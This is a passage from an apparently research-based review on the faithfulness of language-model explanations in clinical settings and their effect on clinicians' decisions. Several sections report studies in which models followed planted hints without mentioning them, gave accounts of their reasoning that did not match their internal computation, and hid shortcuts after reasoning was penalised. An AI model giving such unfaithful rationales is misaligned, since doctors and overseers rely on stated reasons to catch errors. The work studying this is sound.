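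Removals did more harm than good by Afolabi and colleagues' own figures, although their paper reports the opposite. For GPT-5, a removal spoiled a correct answer 5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 31% of the time. But GPT-5 had 92 correct answers and only 8 wrong ones, so an average round of removals spoiled about 4.6 answers (92 × 0.05) and corrected about 2.5 (8 × 0.31). Its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, and the other two models also did worse. The quoted facts were therefore of some use, even though most single removals changed nothing.

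### When either of two findings is enough

Suppose the woman with the bladder infection has poor kidney function and also had a serious lung reaction to nitrofurantoin years ago. Either fact rules the drug out. A model that handles both correctly would respond like this:

| Facts in the record | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Poor kidney function and lung reaction | Cefalexin |
| Lung reaction only | Cefalexin |
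| Poor kidney function only | Cefalexin |
| Neither | Nitrofurantoin |

An ablation test that removes one fact at a time covers only the first three rows. Removing either fact alone doesn't change the answer, so the model scores 0 out of 2, although it used both facts properly. This is the main weakness of single ablation. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can leave such redundant clues in place.

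Blacking out a fact doesn't always remove it, because the text sometimes states it twice. Afolabi and colleagues give the example of a baby boy whose silver hair and repeated infections suggest a rare immune disorder. They blacked out the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so a model could still rely on them.

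One remedy is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of removing a fact over every combination of the other facts. Removing the kidney result changes the recommended drug only when the lung reaction is also missing from the record, so the kidney result's value is (0 + 1)/2 = ½. The lung reaction's value is also ½, whereas single ablation gives both facts zero.

Redundancy could also explain why correct answers to easy questions got such low scores. Suppose a case contains n findings that point to the right diagnosis, and the model cites them all but needs only k of them, in any combination, to reach that diagnosis. If n = k, removing any one finding changes the answer and the score is 1, but if n = k + 1, removing one finding never changes the answer and the score is 0. The model reasons the same way in both cases, so the score measures how many clues the question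 writer supplied. Models are also most likely to answer correctly when a question has spare clues.

The results fit this account. Bolla and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of the models answered them correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on the 102 easiest questions and 0.382 on the 23 hardest, and the other models also tended to score higher on harder questions.

But other explanations fit too. Models may have seen these public exam questions in training and recognised them from a few words, or used the kind of shortcut that Bolla and colleagues suspect. Inconsistent answers to the harder questions would also produce this trend.

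Removing several findings at once would help distinguish between these explanations. If a model keeps its answer after losing all five concepts it cited, redundancy among those concepts cannot be the reason. Testing every combination of five concepts takes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 runs per question instead of 5. For the 900 pairs of model and question in the study by Bolla and colleagues, that means 27,900 runs instead of 4,500, which is feasible for a research team. Neither they nor Afolabi and colleagues tested combinations, although both suggest it as a next step. Until someone does, redundancy is a good reason not to read 23.3% as the share of cited concepts that the models used.

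Models can also pick an answer option because it is familiar, as the test by Bedi and colleagues suggested. Even when every finding is removed from the newborn's case, a model may still pick "low parathyroid hormone" from the list for that reason.

### Hints the models followed but seldom mentioned

Redundancy is much less of a problem when the tester adds an influence instead of removing one. Afolabi and colleagues put a line at the end of each question stating that a particular option was correct, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. When the hint was right, the models followed it almost every time. These are the results when it was wrong:

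| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Rationale mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint equally often whether or not its rationale mentioned it.

A model that accepts a flat statement that an answer is correct may be following what it takes to be an instruction, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about its medical knowledge. The model's failure to mention the hint is more troubling. In a clinic, a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might act as a similar hint. If the model adopts that diagnosis and cites only the symptoms in its rationale, the doctor may believe that the letter and the model reached it independently.

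The zeros may somewhat understate how often the models mentioned the hints. A program searched the rationales for phrases such as "according to the hint" and could have missed subtler wording. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason at length before replying, and the researchers examined only the replies. But clinicians often see only a few sentences of reasoning too.

Afolabi and colleagues found that the order of the answer options had little influence on the models' answers. They showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question whose correct answer was a different option. The models wrongly chose B only 1 to 2% of the time. But when Xu and colleagues shuffled the options of the questions themselves, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. Although GPT-4o-mini is an older and weaker model, a drop that large is surprising, and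 the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions posted on Reddit. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings and scored GPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three models about equally. These ratings measure how plausible the answers seem, not whether the models' stated reasons match what drove the answers. Although the physicians scored GPT-5 highest, its rationales never mentioned the planted hints.

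### Must a rationale mention everything that mattered?

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model doesn't mention a hint it was given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation of an answer unless someone has checked it by other means. It should name all the important causes of the answer and correctly describe how they led to it, though it need not list every computation in the model. The paper cites experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned an answer planted as a hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

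Barez and colleagues think the mismatch between a model's rationale and its computation comes partly from how language models are built. A model processes a question along many routes at once, but a written rationale is a single sequence of sentences that can describe only some of them. They also worry about how other researchers use rationales. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, with extra checks for medicine and two other high-stakes fields. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the rationale being a true account of the model's computation.

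An earlier version of their paper circulated in 2025. In reply, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models on general science and reasoning questions, with hints such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The usual hint test classed at least 80% of the rationales as unfaithful.

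Zaman and Srivastava then replaced those supposedly unfaithful rationales with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the set-ups, and 60% in one. The models had therefore been using some of the rationales that didn't mention the hint. A further analysis showed that a hint can affect the answer through a rationale that doesn't mention it. For example, a model that has read the professor's opinion may write an argument for the professor's answer, and that argument may then influence the model's choice.

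They also generated 128 rationales for each question, to see whether a model that omits the hint once might mention it on another attempt. If n of the rationales led to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen rationales mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 90% for one model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, and below 50% for the other two. When the researchers hid the hint in the formatting or in a data tag, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness, since more attempts should not help a model whose rationales are truly unfaithful.

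The 90% is less reassuring for a clinician, who normally reads one rationale. If each rationale independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but the one the clinician reads would omit it 87% of the time.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all rationales are faithful, and Barez and colleagues now mention the other paper's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. They mostly disagree about whether to call a rationale that omits a cause unfaithful or incomplete. For a doctor, that matters less than which cause is missing. If the model also considered the patient's age and didn't mention it, little harm is done. But if it copied a wrong diagnosis from a referral letter without saying so, the rationale is misleading, even if every reason it gives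 is true and the model used them all.

Redundant reasons are also a problem for Barez and colleagues, who count a reasoning step as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. By that standard, a doctor who rules out nitrofurantoin because of both poor kidney function and a past lung reaction has given two irrelevant reasons, since either one alone would rule out the drug. The standard works better if the tester changes several steps at once.

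### Harder questions and newer models

All three medical studies tested faithfulness with multiple-choice questions rather than treatment plans for real patients, which probably matters a great deal. Barez and colleagues discuss some researchers' argument that models need their written steps only for difficult problems. The models that Xu and colleagues tested answered just as well with no rationale, so damaging the rationale unsurprisingly had little effect. A model that has to balance five illnesses and a dozen drugs may depend on its written steps much more. If so, rationales could be most faithful in the cases where doctors most need them, but nobody has run these tests on such cases.

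Newer models won't necessarily be easier to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) at Google describe a training run in which a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, after which the model was less open about the shortcuts it took. Neither finding is about medicine, but clinical tools often run on general-purpose models.

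Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine its internal activity as it works. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal activity combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations, but when the researchers asked how it found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another experiment, a model received a hint that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4. Its written steps looked like a calculation leading to 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate number that would produce 4.

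In the nitrofurantoin example, such methods might show that the kidney result and the lung reaction both contributed, even though removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. The most detailed methods take a lot of resources and are hard to apply to large models, while the less demanding ones often show only that some activity accompanies an answer, not that it causes it. Redundancy can also be a problem when researchers switch off part of the network to see what it does, because another part may take over. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet normally can't see the model's internal activity, so it would have to rely on the supplier for such tests or run its own tests by editing the questions.

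## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

An explanation that doesn't match what drove the model's answer could still be useful if it helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Several recent experiments have tested this by showing people a model's advice with and without explanations. The explanations often made people more likely to follow correct advice. None of the experiments clearly showed that explanations made people better at rejecting wrong advice, and they made laypeople and medical students worse at it.

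### Trust and discrimination

An explanation helps clinicians tell good advice from bad if it widens the gap between the share of correct advice they follow and the share of wrong advice they follow. Researchers often ask clinicians how much they trust a tool, but measuring this gap is a better test, because an explanation that makes clinicians trust every recommendation more will also make them accept more of the wrong ones.

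In a hypothetical example, a model gives correct advice for 80 of every 100 patients. For simplicity, we assume doctors decide correctly when they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice, and incorrectly otherwise.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
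| Discriminating explanation | 85% | 15% | 71% | 85% |

Doctors would rate the persuasive explanation higher in a survey of trust. It also leads to more correct decisions than no explanation, but only because the model is usually right and doctors defer to it more. They also follow 50% of the model's wrong advice instead of 30%, and if some of those mistakes are missed emergencies, patients could be worse off overall.

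Explanations can also raise trust without improving accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that analyses skin images, not a language model. Its explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but not their accuracy. A follow-up with 76 participants, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with predictions alone. A review of 45 studies, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), concludes that explanations can increase trust but may also make clinicians trust incorrect recommendations too much.

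### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different kinds of explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly chose 24 of the radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

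- a plain answer, with little or no explanation (24 radiologists)
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis (23 radiologists)

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain answer and 2.5 points higher with the list, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

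Their figures on adherence give only partial support to that conclusion. These are the shares of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's (for the list, its first diagnosis):

| Format | Correct diagnosis, correct explanation | Correct diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
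| List | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

When the explanation was incorrect, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses and 30.4% of wrong ones, a gap of 64 points. With the plain answer, the gap was 51 points. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were therefore better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, but only because they accepted more of the correct ones. They accepted wrong diagnoses as often as with the plain answer.

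The list of five diagnoses was far worse. When its explanation was incorrect, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses slightly more often than correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list feels complete, so radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses. That could explain why they chose from the list, but not why they so often chose the first item. The first item was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the correct diagnosis was further down the list.

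Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often with an incorrect explanation as with a correct one, which suggests that they paid little attention to the reasoning. If they had been checking it step by step, mistakes should have made them more doubtful, even when the diagnosis was correct. Perhaps they compared the diagnosis with the scan and skimmed the explanation.

All of these numbers have limitations. The model was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the plain answer, so one unusual case could change the figures noticeably. The study also counted a radiologist's diagnosis as adherence whenever it matched the model's, even if the radiologist would have reached it alone.

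Better advice may also account for some of the 12.2 points, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it gave a plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues looked separately at the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists' accuracy there was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. A different analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning.

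The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem with the list.

### Medical students with money at stake

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in Wuhan to choose drugs. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions and divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be correct. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change the percentages. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four advice formats:

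- one recommended drug
- two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%
- one recommended drug and a written explanation
- two drugs with probabilities and a written explanation

For example, GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug for a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and abnormal blood fats, and fenofibrate a 30% chance. Its explanation covered his test results and gave reasons for choosing each drug.

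The students earned money for accurate beliefs. If p is the probability a student gave to a drug, and x is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the others, the payment in yuan was

2 − Σ (p − x)²

with the sum taken over all five drugs. This rule makes it pay to be honest. Suppose a student thinks drug B has a 70% chance of being correct and drug A has 30%. If she reports exactly that, she earns 1.82 yuan if B is correct and 1.02 if A is, an average of 1.58. If she exaggerates and puts everything on B, she earns 2 yuan or nothing, an average of only 1.40. More accurate answers also raised more money for patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

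GPT-4o was right in about 73% of the cases. The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the correct drug after seeing the advice:

| Format | Model right, no explanation | Model right, explanation | Model wrong, no explanation | Model wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
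| Both formats together | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Since the model was usually right, the average effect was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

This calculation counts every mistake equally. Explanations would do more harm than good if the mistakes they caused were more than about 3.5 times as harmful as the mistakes they prevented.

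The loss was greatest among students who had started with the right drug. When the model then recommended a wrong one, they gave the right drug a 35.7% probability without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations helped most when students had started with a wrong drug and the model recommended the right one, raising the probability they gave the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%.

Khanna and colleagues theorize that the explanations were equally persuasive whether GPT-4o was right or wrong. In their model, a convincing explanation multiplies the weight a student gives to the recommended drug. Suppose a student initially gives each drug a 20% chance of being the right choice and knows that GPT-4o is right 73% of the time. After seeing its recommendation, she should give that drug a 73% chance. If a convincing explanation doubles the drug's weight relative to the others, she will give it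 84%, although she has learned nothing new about whether GPT-4o is right.

The students' behaviour broadly fits this theory. The researchers used each change in a student's belief to infer how accurate the student thought GPT-4o was. Explanations raised that figure from 84% to 88% when the model was right, and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong. The increases were nearly the same, as one would expect if students could not tell a sound explanation from a misleading one.

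Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations do more harm when the model states probabilities, because students did 6.6 points worse with an explanation when they saw probabilities and 3.1 points worse when they saw a single drug. The evidence for this is weak, since the two estimates have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points and the 3.5-point difference between them could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, students who saw probabilities and an explanation also gave the correct drug slightly more weight (11.6%) than students who saw one drug and no explanation (10.4%). Probabilities without an explanation protected students best from wrong advice, though these students also benefited least from correct advice.

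*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial, with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, but correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

### How much training protects

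Practising doctors may be harder to mislead. In August 2026, Orson Xu of Columbia University and his co-authors published an experiment in Nature Medicine in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, looked at photographs of skin and saw a model's prediction. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the researchers compared a prediction and confidence level alone with three kinds of explanation: similar images, a heat map, and a language model's plain-language account.

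When laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, the language model's explanations affected them more than any other format, in both directions. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the model was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Xu in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI. If both figures are percentage points, a model would have to be right at least 62% of the time to avoid lowering laypeople's overall accuracy (21 / (13 + 21) = 0.62).

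The model in the study was good enough to improve laypeople's overall performance. However, Zewe reports that most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which matters less than catching a cancer. Laypeople also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Training protected the physicians from bad explanations. Their accuracy held steady when the model was wrong, even if its explanation was convincing. But they gained little from good explanations. They did best when they saw only the prediction, and the language model's explanations helped them less than any other kind.

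The comparison between laypeople and physicians isn't entirely fair, because the physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin disease. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts' ability to compare the model's reasons with what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

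The students in Wuhan who had first chosen the correct drug still gave it much less weight after reading an argument for another one. This suggests that recognizing bad advice takes more than knowing the right answer. A student can remember which drug is usual for a condition without knowing enough to find the flaw in an argument for a different one.

People in the dermatology study also deferred more when they saw the model's answer before forming their own. Even physicians did this, especially when the answer came with a language model's explanation. Zewe reports that it might be more effective to make users state a diagnosis before the system suggests others. That seems sensible, but it won't be enough for everyone, because the students in Wuhan had already recorded their own beliefs when they saw the advice.

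The radiologists may have resisted wrong diagnoses fairly well partly because they could check them against the scans. If the model's reasoning mentioned a liver lesion, they could look for it. The Wuhan students had only their memory of pharmacology and the same paragraph about the patient that the model was given.

### Reasons that clinicians can check

An explanation can help clinicians tell good advice from bad only if it differs between the two in a way they can notice. Fluent prose usually shows no such difference. A claim with a link to a guideline might show one, because the clinician can open the guideline and check whether it agrees. The guideline passage could be a good reason to choose a recommended drug even if it played no part in the model's choice.

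Atomic fact-checking is an attempt to provide such explanations. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which software splits an answer into single claims, checks each against passages from guidelines, and rewrites any that are wrong. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tests how clinicians respond to cancer treatment recommendations when each claim has a link to its source.

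A randomised trial collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, an effect of 0.94 standard deviations. More traditional explanations had effects of 0.25 to 0.50.

This is a large increase in trust, but it isn't evidence that clinicians got better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. The trial's abstract reports no results for wrong recommendations and doesn't say whether there were any. Suppose that 80% of the recommendations had been correct. Clinicians who spotted every error, trusting about 83% of the correct recommendations and none of the wrong ones, would have expressed trust 66.5% of the time. Clinicians who couldn't spot errors at all, and trusted 66.5% of both kinds, would have produced the same overall figure.

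*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether cited sources help clinicians tell good advice from bad. The researchers built a tool that answers questions about skin disease with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the tool's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

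Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions where either the physician or the tool was right, but not both. This avoids the problem in the radiology study, where agreement could be a coincidence.

| | At least one source seemed to support the tool | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right: physician switched to its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Tool wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

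Most physicians gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the tool's wrong one. Apparent support was of some use in judging the tool's answers. When the tool and a physician disagreed, the tool was right 84% of the time if a source seemed to support it (121 of 144) and 67% of the time if none did (50 of 75). But physicians reacted much more strongly than that difference justified, abandoning their own answers about 75% of the time when they saw support and about 25% of the time when they didn't.

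The physicians' caution about unsupported answers saved them from 23 wrong answers but led them to miss 33 correct ones. If they had switched to the tool's answer every time they disagreed with it, they would have been right in 171 of the 219 cases instead of 141. This comparison again counts all mistakes equally, and it applies only to a tool that was right far more often than the physicians when they disagreed.

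The study can't show that the sources caused these results, because every physician saw the sources and decided whether they supported the answer. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously. The figures for wrong answers also come from only 48 decisions.

Automatic checks could replace some of the reading. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim in an answer against European heart guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 claims that had passed and found five errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% among all the claims that passed. The errors were subtle. For instance, two answers gave a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

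Small error rates add up over a long answer. If an answer contains ten such claims and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 28%. A busy clinician who sees ten links could easily miss a difference of five beats per minute.

A second model helped find these errors. Of the accepted claims it disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of a random sample. A tool could highlight the disputed claims, which might help clinicians tell good advice from bad because, unlike a persuasive paragraph, the highlights would appear more often when the advice was wrong. Researchers would still need to test whether clinicians read the highlighted claims and make better decisions.

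Checking each claim also can't reveal what an answer leaves out, and most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. In the bladder infection example, the doctor could confirm that every claim in the rationale agrees with a guideline and still miss the patient's allergy, because the answer left out the old letter.

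## How do clinicians respond when the advice is wrong, and when it is right?

Clinicians can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested whether doctors follow wrong advice, and many did. In a large trial in working clinics in Kenya, clinicians failed to use good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

### Planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a model's mistakes. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary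 references. The researchers gave half the physicians access to error-free recommendations and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for the other half.

The physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's main result is an adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects that affect scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance differences between the groups could easily explain why the raw and adjusted gaps differ.

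Both figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other cases, the gap in those three was about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would mislead doctors in this way. This is a fair criticism of calling the result automation bias, because the trial did not test whether physicians would have done just as badly with the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group without advice. If these physicians would have scored 75% on their own, for example, the flawed advice barely lowered their scores, and most of the gap came from the help the other group received.

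The objection matters less to a patient, who gets the wrong diagnosis either way, but it does affect how to fix the problem. If doctors trust a model no more than they trust a textbook, warning them about AI in particular will not help much.

An earlier pilot study with general practitioners, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), did have a baseline, because the doctors assessed skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. In everyday cases, correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct management plans fell by 29. The doctors were also slightly more confident after reading the wrong advice.

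Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

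### A traffic light for the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether nudges could make doctors less likely to accept wrong advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for both groups contained planted errors in three of the six cases.

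One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians in this group scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

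A traffic light, like highlighting on disputed claims, should warn doctors more often when the advice is wrong. That may be easier in an experiment than in a clinic, because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice, which gave other models a good chance of noticing them. If ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, other models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, and the light would stay green. The overall score also doesn't show which signal helped, or whether physicians rejected more wrong advice or made better use of correct advice.

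### When patients' results contradict the model

The physicians in these experiments never found out what happened to their patients. In practice, doctors often see the outcomes and might learn from them that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether they do in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), which reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. The instructions said that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, the classification was wrong, and the drug had the same effect in both groups.

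In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
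|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients labeled "low sensitivity". In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked out.

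Part of the problem in the first experiment is that acting on the label made it look correct. At the treatment rates in the table, these are the shares of patients who would recover:

"High sensitivity": 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% = 65%

"Low sensitivity": 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% = 48%

A physician could see that more of the "high sensitivity" patients got better, but this happened only because more of them had received the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery rates only among patients who had received it. The pneumonia patients with asthma posed a similar problem, since their treatment had affected the outcomes that the model learned from.

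This explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because 70% of patients recovered whatever their label or treatment. A typical physician treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, enough of each to suggest that the drug made little difference.

In these deliberately artificial experiments, the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no other facts about the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system can be reasonable in that position, especially as nobody had said whether the system was experimental. But this justifies the physicians' treatment decisions better than it justifies their ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 results.

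An earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public, produced the same pattern without explicitly saying that an AI had made the classification. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point that the source of wrong information may not matter much.

### Good advice that doctors don't use

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 did worse at diagnostic reasoning than the model alone. Their median score was 76%, compared with 92% for the model and 74% for doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 may have rejected its good suggestions or not known how to ask for them, but the trial did not test which.

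A study of a diagnostic AI that was not a language model gives clearer evidence that clinicians reject correct advice. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024) analyses 359 decisions in which the AI was right and the clinician had initially been wrong. After seeing the AI's answer, clinicians were still wrong in 170 of them, or 47%. When the system also explained its answer, this fell only to 160.

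Goh and colleagues had a better result when they tested management decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy or start a drug. In their trial, which also supplied the physicians' scores for the comparison with o1, 92 physicians used either GPT-4 and ordinary references or the references alone. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher after adjustment. They averaged 43.0%, close to the 43.7% GPT-4 scored alone, so there was no sign that they did worse than the model by ignoring its advice.

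However, the scoring gave credit for good answers and deducted nothing for bad ones, so it could not detect the harm from following a bad suggestion. In a separate analysis, raters judged that 7.7% of the answers from physicians with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those from physicians without it. Physicians with GPT-4 also wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced their advantage to 3.7 points.

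Wrongly rejected recommendations are also harder to identify in management than in diagnosis. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule. The best plan may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, but repeated scans for one with a limited life expectancy. A doctor who rejects the model's plan may have information about the patient that the model lacks.

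### Should the doctor or the model go first?

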